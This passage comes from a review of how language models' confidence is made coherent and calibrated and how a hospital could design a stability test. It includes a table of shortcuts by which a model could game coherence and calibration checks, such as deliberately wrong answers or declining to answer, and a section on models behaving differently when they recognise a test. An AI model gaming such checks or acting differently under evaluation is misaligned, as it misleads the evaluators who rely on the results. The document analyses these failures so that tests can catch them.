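Some of the improvement came from prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. Without that analysis, the ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers cut its ECE from 0.37 to just 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and also uses confidence that the model expresses within its reasoning.

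The training also made the model more coherent, even though the reward scores each answer separately. On HotpotQA, the model's confidences in rival answers added up to about 1. On unfamiliar questions the total still exceeded 1, but by less than after ordinary training.

### Penalising contradictions directly

Developers can also penalize incoherence directly during training. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the size of the best Dutch book against a model as the penalty. Calculating this penalty doesn't require knowing the right answers, so developers could train on questions that nobody can answer yet.

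In the CoherenceBench study, Matta and colleagues trained models with Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalises Dutch book losses on four kinds of logical relation. This improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, both on questions like those in training and on different ones. The result is hard to weigh because the abstract reporting it gives no figures and compares the methods only on coherence. A later paper by the same team also omits the method and describes training against coherence violations as unexplored.

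*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports more detailed experiments on the same idea and gives a theoretical reason why ordinary pretraining leaves models incoherent. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and each group tends to write in its own style, so that style identifies a writer's view 80% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% when a question is in the first style and 20% when it is in the second. If the model trades at those odds, a bettor can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true for 20 cents, sell it back for 80, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text or a larger model doesn't help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

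One objection is that a model that has learned to predict authors is right to use style, since style is evidence about what an author will write next. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that users want to know whether a claim is true, and their choice of wording or format is usually no evidence of that.

In the experiments on models with up to seven billion parameters, a bettor could initially guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Training against the bettor cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, and the improvement extended to a logical pattern not included in the training. But half the runs ended with the model giving uninformative answers, which can satisfy the negation rule as well as informed ones. Adding a calibration term prevented this without reducing accuracy. In a comparison run, training with the calibration term but without the bettor reduced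 the profit from negations by a factor of about 2.4, but the term didn't explain the improvement across question formats.

The largest model's incoherence fell almost to zero, but the model was also nearly certain about most statements. Dragonevskiy attributes part of its apparent coherence to this overconfidence and notes that the training did not reduce factual errors.

### Learning what should change an answer

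Kim and colleagues found that models' probabilities drifted when the models answered one question repeatedly. They then fine-tuned models with a loss that enforces the martingale property, which substantially reduced the drift without lowering accuracy. However, a model could achieve this by learning to ignore the preceding text. That is harmless when the text contains only the model's own guesses, but harmful when it contains new evidence, such as a scan result.

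Training on examples of good updating avoids this difficulty, because the examples include evidence that should change the answer. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds and learn after each round which flight the user preferred. One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned from the user's choices. Another had learned from the recommendations, right and wrong, of a program that applies Bayes' rule to the user's choices so far.

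On new cases, the version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the true choices and 33% for guessing. A likely reason is that the user's first choice depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, while the program's recommendation shows what the evidence supports so far.

Some advantage for the program-trained version is unsurprising, since the score measures agreement with the program it learned to copy, so the errors are more informative than the score. When the program-trained version was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version. Under Bayes' rule the order of the evidence should not matter, and changing it made no significant difference to either version. These tests all involved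 flights, but Andrews cites earlier work in which Qiu and colleagues, who built the models, found that the gains carried over to new tasks.

Xu and colleagues taught a model to keep an answer when the surrounding text changes, using a method they call Structure-Aware Training. They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B mostly got wrong and first trained it on many paraphrases of each question and answer. They then froze one copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy to give the same answers as the teacher even when other text came before the question. Some of that text was about related facts, and some was general or irrelevant.

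| Training | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the fact | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Questions based on supporting text | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Structure-Aware Training | 93.0% | 60.6% |

The paper summarises this as a reduction in brittleness of about 30%. This is close to the difference in accuracy under pressure, which is 27 or 30 percentage points depending on the comparison. If brittleness is measured by accuracy lost, the reduction is 38%, because the new method lost 32 points and the better of the other two methods lost 52.

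The improvement carried over to misleading agents and documents, which were not part of the training. But the test covered the same 100 facts, so it doesn't show that the model became steadier about anything else. The test also never presented a correct document when the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to make a model hold on to false beliefs despite contrary evidence.

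### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Users who can't retrain a model can still adjust its confidence. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) observe that a model may assign higher confidence to a claim simply because the question mentions it. For example, a model that has no information about a person might assign 60% confidence to the claim that they were born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that they were born in 1990.

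Their method, DINCO, has the model produce rival answers and rate each one in a separate conversation. It then divides:

Corrected confidence = confidence in the claim / total confidence in the claim and its rivals

Suppose the doctor asks for the main cause of the swollen calf, and the model gives 80% to a clot, 50% to a pulled muscle and 30% to a ruptured cyst. The total is 160%, so the corrected confidence in a clot is 0.80 / 1.60, or 50%. If the total is below 100%, DINCO doesn't change the confidence, because the list may have missed a plausible answer. A second model gives less weight to rivals that overlap with each other or don't contradict the original claim, so "DVT", which is a type of clot, shouldn't count against "a clot".

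DINCO then averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree. If six of ten sampled answers are "a clot", the final confidence is (0.50 + 0.60) / 2, or 55%. The two signals can differ considerably. In a test of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, the answer the model was most likely to write was also its highest-rated answer for only 592 questions.

On the same questions, the total confidence was higher on average when the model's answer was wrong, so dividing by it tends to lower confidence more for wrong answers. The division can therefore change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, which a simple temperature adjustment to a single confidence score can't do. Compared with the next best method, DINCO lowered the ECE by an average of 0.099 on TriviaQA with four small open models, and by 0.092 on SimpleQA with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ten calls to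 the model, DINCO outperformed a method that measures agreement among 100 samples.

DINCO can't correct a mistake when the model's confidences are coherent. If the model gives 95% to the wrong diagnosis and almost nothing to the others, the total is close to 100%, so DINCO barely changes the confidence.

Paleka and colleagues tried a more general repair in 2024. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a forecasting question, generates logically related ones and asks the original model, GPT-4o mini, for the probability of each. It then replaces these probabilities with the coherent set that a bettor would use to guarantee the largest profit, and returns the new probability for the original question. For the earlier pair of 50% and 60%, it returns about 45%.

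A single repair doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose a model forecasts 50%, 60% and 70% for three successive paraphrases of a question. Repairing the first forecast against the second gives about 55%, and repairing the second against the third gives about 65%, so the first two repaired forecasts still disagree. The researchers therefore applied the repair repeatedly, up to four times. This takes a lot of computation, since four rounds on negation require 16 forecasts for one question.

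The repairs made forecasts more coherent on the checks they used, most of all on negation. They did not reliably improve coherence on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. A rule that makes two conflicting forecasts agree doesn't show which one was further from the truth.

### Coherence as a by-product

Training a model on the outcomes of real events improved its coherence without targeting it. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the outcomes and tested it on later events. Its accuracy and calibration improved, and the calibration gains carried over to general benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

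They also ran Paleka's long-range checks on the model and found it much more consistent. Andrews points out that the training reduced arbitrage violations even though it did not target consistency directly. A model that learns more about what tends to happen should be more likely to give compatible answers to related questions.

ArbitrageForecaster edited a model's output, while Chandak and colleagues changed the model, so the comparison isn't controlled. The 2024 result therefore doesn't rule out that training for coherence could improve accuracy.

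Chandak and colleagues also found that the reward Damani's team used gave their own model too little incentive to explore on hard questions. This may be because, under the formula p², raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 if the reward is for accuracy alone. They therefore added an extra reward for accuracy, which leaves the incentive for honest confidence intact, whereas rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse.

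Outcome training can also teach a model when to look for information. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on prediction-market questions. Its calibration error fell by 31% and its accuracy rose, while its average searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey, warns that rewarding outcomes alone may in some set-ups teach a model to repeat base rates, which would make it calibrated but uninformative. The survey also describes a separate forecast-correcting program that outperformed fine-tuning a model for forecasting, and calls for comparisons that use equal data and computing power.

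### How a model could pass without improving

Several of these methods risk rewarding a shortcut, and each shortcut looks good on one measure and bad on another.

| Shortcut | What it satisfies | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The same confidence for every answer | Stability and robustness, and calibration if the number equals average accuracy | Sensitivity and AUROC |
| 50% for every statement | Negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks | Conditional checks and AUROC |
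| Nearly 100% for every answer | The conditioning rule | The total across rival answers |
| Deliberately wrong answers at 0% | Calibration and the Brier score | Accuracy |
| Declining to answer | Tests that count contradictions | The share of questions answered |
| Never revising an answer | Tests that challenge only right answers | Corrections when good evidence shows the model is wrong |

Mohammad and Hasan measured how much declining to answer can distort a ranking. On 204 logic problems, Qwen2.5-3B had an average contradiction score of only 0.025, but it gave a definite answer on just 7.4% of them. TinyLlama, a smaller model, gave a definite answer on 79.4% and violated the negation rule on every problem. A test that counted only contradictions would rank Qwen far ahead, even though Qwen left most of the problems undecided.

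To rule out the last shortcut for Structure-Aware Training, a tester would have to start with a false belief and show the model a reliable document that corrects it.

Training a model on two measures together does not always stop it from exploiting both. Xia and colleagues combine stability with sensitivity, which exposes a model that gives every answer the same confidence. But a model could learn to give 90% to whichever answer it produces most often and 10% to any other. It would score a perfect 1 for stability and 0.80 for sensitivity, even on questions where its usual answer is wrong. Neither measure depends on whether the answer is correct, so detecting this shortcut requires one that does, such as the Brier score.

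## How should a stability test be designed and read?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model's answers are steady enough for doctors to rely on. Its testers choose 200 yes-or-no questions, each about a different patient, such as whether a woman with a swollen calf has a clot. They write five wordings of every question and send each wording to the model five times, in a new conversation each time. This gives 200 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 base responses.

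### The extra versions

To test how the model responds to evidence, the testers take one wording of each question and make three versions, each with one added sentence. The first adds a test result that points towards "yes", the second adds a result that points towards "no", and the third adds an irrelevant remark of about the same length. Five runs of each version produce 3,000 responses. To test how the model responds to an objection, the testers make two copies of each of the 1,000 base conversations that used the chosen wording. The doctor replies "I don't think that's right" in one copy and "Please answer again" in the other. This adds 2,000 responses, for a total of 10,000.

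For each response, the testers save the full text, the answer, the confidence and whether the answer was right. They also record the question, wording, run, date, model version and settings. They then convert each confidence into a probability of "yes", so that 70% confidence in "no" becomes 30%. Without this step, a model that switched from "yes" at 70% to "no" at 70% would appear not to have changed.

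| Source of change | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Runs of the same wording |
| Wording | Averages for the five wordings of a question, after subtracting what chance alone would produce |
| New evidence | The version with a test result and the version with an irrelevant remark |
| Objection | The two copies of the same conversation |
| An update to the model | The same few questions on the first and last day |

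The irrelevant remark matters because extra text can shift a model's confidence by itself, as Zhang and colleagues' sentence about a toaster did. Testers should also write all the wordings before seeing any results. Dixon fixes in advance the ways a case can be presented and combines each with every set of evidence, so nobody can keep adjusting the prompt until the model looks good.

The wordings must also mean the same thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models as raters, treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument. For example, a model can reasonably give different answers to "Does she have a clot?" and "Does she have a clot that needs treatment?" because they are different questions.

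### Splitting the variation

The 5,000 base probabilities vary for three reasons, and their variance is approximately the sum of three parts:

Total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings + variance between runs

The run variance is the variance of the five probabilities under one wording, averaged over all wordings. To estimate the wording variance, the testers average the five runs of each wording and calculate the variance of these averages within each question. Some of that variance comes from chance differences between runs, so they subtract a fifth of the run variance. They estimate the question variance in the same way from the 200 question averages, subtracting a fifth of the wording variance and a twenty-fifth of the run variance. The numbers below are invented.

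| Source | Observed variance | Subtract | Result | Share of total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.0200 | – | 0.020 | 22% | 14 points |
| Wordings | 0.0140 | 0.0040 | 0.010 | 11% | 10 points |
| Questions | 0.0628 | 0.0028 | 0.060 | 67% | 24 points |

Patients differ, so the hospital wants the probability to vary between questions. Variation from rewording a question or resending the same text is a fault. Here, resending the same text moves the probability more than rewording it does.

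With only one run of each wording, the testers could not have separated the effect of wording from random variation between runs. They might have attributed the whole variance of 0.030 within questions to wording, when only a third of it was due to wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) has this limitation. It tested models on typos, stray punctuation and paraphrases, and attributed more than 25% of the variance in correctness to such changes for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and about half for most of the open models. Each version was run only once, so the paper describes these estimates as upper bounds.

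A share of variance also depends on the questions. If all 200 patients had similar symptoms, the variance between questions would shrink and the wording share would grow, even though the model was no more sensitive to wording. The standard deviations avoid this problem. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, shows how splitting the variance can reveal differences that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, their results on the table questions were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions.

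### 5,000 responses but 200 patients

Suppose the model is right in 70% of the base responses. If all 5,000 were independent, the standard error of that figure would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5,000), or 0.65 percentage points. But if the model always gives the same answer to a question, the other 24 responses about each patient add no information, and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points.

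Real tests fall between these extremes. If m responses to each question have an average correlation of ρ with each other, the variance is larger than under independence by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

which statisticians call the design effect. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the correlation on 99 programming problems, with 16 models and five runs per prompt. The median was 0.744. About 80% of the problems were ones that a model either solved in all five runs or failed in all five. If the hospital's 25 responses per patient were as strongly correlated, the design effect would be about 19. The 5,000 responses would be worth about 265 independent ones, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The true correlation is probably a little lower, since the hospital also varies the wording.

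The simplest remedy is to average the 25 results for each patient and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for repeated answers and gives a formula for clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that clustering by passage raised its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. If the hospital had written four questions about each of 50 patients, it would have to cluster by patient. The software package *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

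The right standard error also depends on what the hospital wants to know. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For these 200 patients, the only uncertainty comes from the model's own variation, and with the same correlation the standard error is about 0.33 points. For future patients it is 2.8, so the naive 0.65 is too large in the first case and too small in the second. When Zhou and colleagues used the wider intervals that new problems require, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs of models in their ranking.

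Using the same wordings for every question adds another source of error. Suppose the hospital uses the same five instructions for every patient ("Answer yes or no", "Give your opinion", and so on), and one of them makes the model more cautious about every patient. Adding patients won't average this out, because there are still only five instructions. In the invented example, the average probability of "yes" has a standard error of 1.8 points. If 0.002 of the wording variance comes from instructions that affect all patients alike, that variance divided by five adds 0.0004 to the squared standard error, and the standard error rises to 2.7 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds up terms of this kind for questions, prompts, runs and judging models. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70%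 smaller than the corrected ones.

For measuring accuracy, these results favour spending money on more questions rather than more repetition. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. A stability test, however, measures the variation between runs, so it has to ask each question more than once. Lowering the temperature would reduce the variation the test is meant to measure, so it makes sense only if the hospital will use the model at that setting.

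For comparisons, such as an objection against a neutral reply, the testers should take the difference for each question and calculate the standard error of the 200 differences. Hard patients then add little noise, because each is compared with themselves. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about six points. That is enough to detect losses as large as those in the UNESCO study of climate questions. Detecting a three-point change would take almost 800 questions. Miller's example gives 969 for a three-point difference between two models, but the correct figure is about 730, because a correlation of 0.5 between their scores halves the variance and the paper reduces it by only a third.

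### The calibration error of a perfect model

Calibration error has a different problem, because chance tends to raise it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with 70% confidence. On average 14 will be right, but 12 or 16 would be unremarkable. The standard deviation of the group's accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, and the average size of the gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.08. The ECE ignores whether a gap is positive or negative, so gaps in different groups can't cancel. A test with ten such groups would therefore give this model an ECE of about 0.08, more than three times the figure Michael and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

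The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of independent answers, so 80 per group would bring it down to 0.04. Using all 5,000 responses puts 500 in each group, but if the model answers each patient's question the same way every time, those 500 contain only 20 independent outcomes and the gap stays at 0.08. It would fall to 0.016 only if all 500 were independent.

Tests of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), the measured ECE of one small DeepSeek model averaged 0.263 on samples of 50 questions and 0.240 on samples of 500. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this upward bias grows as the true error falls, since a model with no calibration error can only appear worse than it is.

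Using fewer, larger groups reduces noise but can hide real errors, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, found that an image classifier's calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 groups but was at least twice that with more groups. The placement of the boundaries also matters. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's ECE on exam questions changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 groups, because most of its confidences were a few round numbers such as 95 and 100. For such a model, testers can group identical confidences, which removes the need for boundaries. Otherwise they can report results for several groupings, as *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does. In one of its groupings, the number of groups is the cube root of the number of answers,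 rounded down, which would be five groups for 200 patients.

A better remedy is to subtract the expected effect of chance. Kumar and colleagues use a formula from weather forecasting that works on squared gaps. For a group of n answers with accuracy a, it replaces the squared gap with

(accuracy − confidence)² − a(1 − a) / (n − 1)

If 16 of 20 answers given at 70% confidence are right, the squared gap is 0.0100, and subtracting the correction of 0.0084 leaves 0.0016. The result will be negative for some groups, and testers should keep those values because setting them to zero would bring the bias back. The formula assumes independent answers, so testers should apply it to one randomly selected response per patient, repeat the selection many times, and average the results.

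*V-ECE* instead learns a correction to the confidences from part of the data and measures how much it helps on the rest. A correction that fits noise won't help on new answers, so this method tends to underestimate the error. In tests with a known true error, its estimate was too high 13% to 34% of the time, compared with 69% to 98% for most methods that learn and measure on the same data. Those tests had at least 915 cases each, so its performance on 200 questions is less certain. All responses about the same patient need to go into the same part, or the method will learn from the answers it is supposed to predict.

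The testers can also simulate a perfectly calibrated model. They keep the real confidences, randomly mark one response per patient right or wrong, using its stated confidence as the probability that it is right, and calculate the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of ECEs to expect from chance alone. For comparing wordings, the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy is more useful than the ECE because chance doesn't bias it in either direction.

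### Faulty keys and faulty judges

Statistical corrections can't fix wrong answers in the key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check answers that a benchmark had marked wrong. In three sets of problems from public sources, 148 of 152 apparent mistakes by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a faulty question, key or grader. On physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit.

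That rise is hard to interpret because the number of questions also fell, from 202 to 116. If the model had failed all 86 of the removed questions, removing them would alone have raised the score to about 82%. The physicists checked only questions that the model had got wrong on every attempt in earlier runs, so they would have missed faulty answer keys that matched the model's answers. The hospital should therefore check a random sample of answers marked right as well as those marked wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a less laborious filter, checking by hand the statistics questions that at most one model had got right, and found two wrong keys.

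Wrong answer keys also make a model look overconfident, as they did in τ-bench. If a model's accuracy and confidence are both 90%, but 5% of the answer keys are wrong, its measured accuracy falls to about 85.5%, and it appears 4.5 points too confident.

For free-text answers, the testers will probably need another model to do the marking. Suppose this judge accepts 95% of right answers and also 20% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% then scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 72.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the calculation:

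True accuracy = (measured accuracy + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Here r is the share of right answers the judge accepts (0.95), and s is the share of wrong answers it rejects (0.80). Both come from a sample that people marked. The result is 0.525 / 0.75, or 70%.

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small denominator magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the denominator can also differ sharply between the models under test. When Gemma 4 marked biology answers, it was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying one model's correction to another can even reverse which one appears better.

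The same could happen within a stability test. After an objection, models may hedge ("a clot is possible, but you may be right"), and a judge that marks plain answers accurately may make mistakes on hedged ones. The hospital should therefore have people mark a sample from every version of the test. Using more than one judge also helps. On a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, differences among three judging models accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judges' prompts accounted for less than 0.5%.

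### Memorised questions, silent updates and models that notice the test

If a question was in the model's training data, the model may recall the answer. It might do well on the original wording and worse on the paraphrases, which would look like sensitivity to wording. Or it might recognise every version and look steadier than it would be with a new patient. The best protection is to write new questions from unpublished cases. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, but according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, language tasks are planned for later.

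A company can also change a hosted model during the test. If the hospital sends one wording on Monday and another on Tuesday, an overnight change to the model will look like an effect of wording. Sending the requests in random order spreads the change over all the wordings. To detect a change, the testers can repeat 20 of the questions every day and compare the variation between days with the variation within a day. Recording the version name isn't enough, because the company may alter the software around a model without renaming it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had no check for such drift.

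Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Replying "I don't think that's right" to every answer, with no explanation, is obviously scripted, and a model that has seen this script in training may keep its answer in the test but still give way to a real doctor. Objections taken from real conversations, with the patients' details removed, would be more natural. Testers can also compare scripted and natural versions and search the reasoning traces for remarks about being tested. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because models often fail to mention hints that affect them.

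### Averages, worst cases and flips

An average is the right summary when a user sends many questions and the mistakes are about equally serious. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong answers to expect next month should use it. But an average can hide what matters to a particular user. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 6.5 percentage points from changes to individual words, such as typos, and at most 0.4 from paraphrases. Its average over four kinds of change was 2.6 points, which doesn't show how the model would perform for a careful typist or a hurried one.

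Accuracy on the worst wording is a suitable measure for users who can't choose the wording or can't undo a mistake, but luck distorts it more than other summaries. Suppose a model is right in 90% of runs whatever the wording. If testers run each of five wordings once, 41% of the questions will have at least one wrong answer, and the model will look sensitive to wording. To avoid this, testers can run each wording five times, use two of those runs to find the worst wording, and measure its accuracy on the other three.

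The share of questions whose answers flip shows changes that cancel out in an average. If a new wording turns ten of 200 patients' answers from right to wrong and another ten from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but 10% of patients get a different answer. The hospital should count flips in each direction and subtract the number that occur between two runs of the same wording. The share of flips matters most when the doctor and the patient's records might use different words for the same case.

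### What to report

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with a standard error based on questions | How often the model is wrong | Whether its confidence gives any warning |
| Confidence minus accuracy, for each wording | Overconfidence that reverses when the wording changes | Opposite errors within one wording |
| Calibration error, corrected for chance | Opposite errors within one wording | Confidence that is the same for every answer |
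| Brier score, split into its parts | False confidence and uninformative confidence | Whether an answer would change on another run |
| AUROC | Confidence that fails to separate right from wrong | Confidence that is too high throughout |
| Variance between runs and between wordings | Unsteady confidence | Mistakes that recur every time |
| Flips in each direction | Changed answers behind a steady average | Changes in confidence alone |
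| Shift after new evidence, beside the correct shift | Ignoring evidence or overreacting to it | Whether the starting probability was right |
| Right answers lost and wrong ones corrected after an objection | Capitulation and stubbornness | Other kinds of pressure |

The best argument for combining the measures into a single score is that few buyers will read nine of them for every model. A single score also makes it harder for a company to advertise only the measure on which its model does well. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, use an overall reliability score that weights its three parts equally.

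An average lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on another. A model that scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for robustness and 0.50 for AUROC has the same average as one that scores 0.80 on all three, even though the first model's confidence is useless for finding its mistakes. Equal weights are also arbitrary, since not every user wants consistency. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still get a high average.

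The hospital could instead set a minimum for each measure and reject any model that falls below one. A good score on one measure then can't make up for a bad score on another, but a small difference can decide whether a model is rejected. If an acceptable model has a 5% chance of failing each of nine independent checks by bad luck, it will fail at least one 37% of the time. The hospital should therefore set minimums only for the failures it can't tolerate, and use new questions to retest a model that narrowly misses one.
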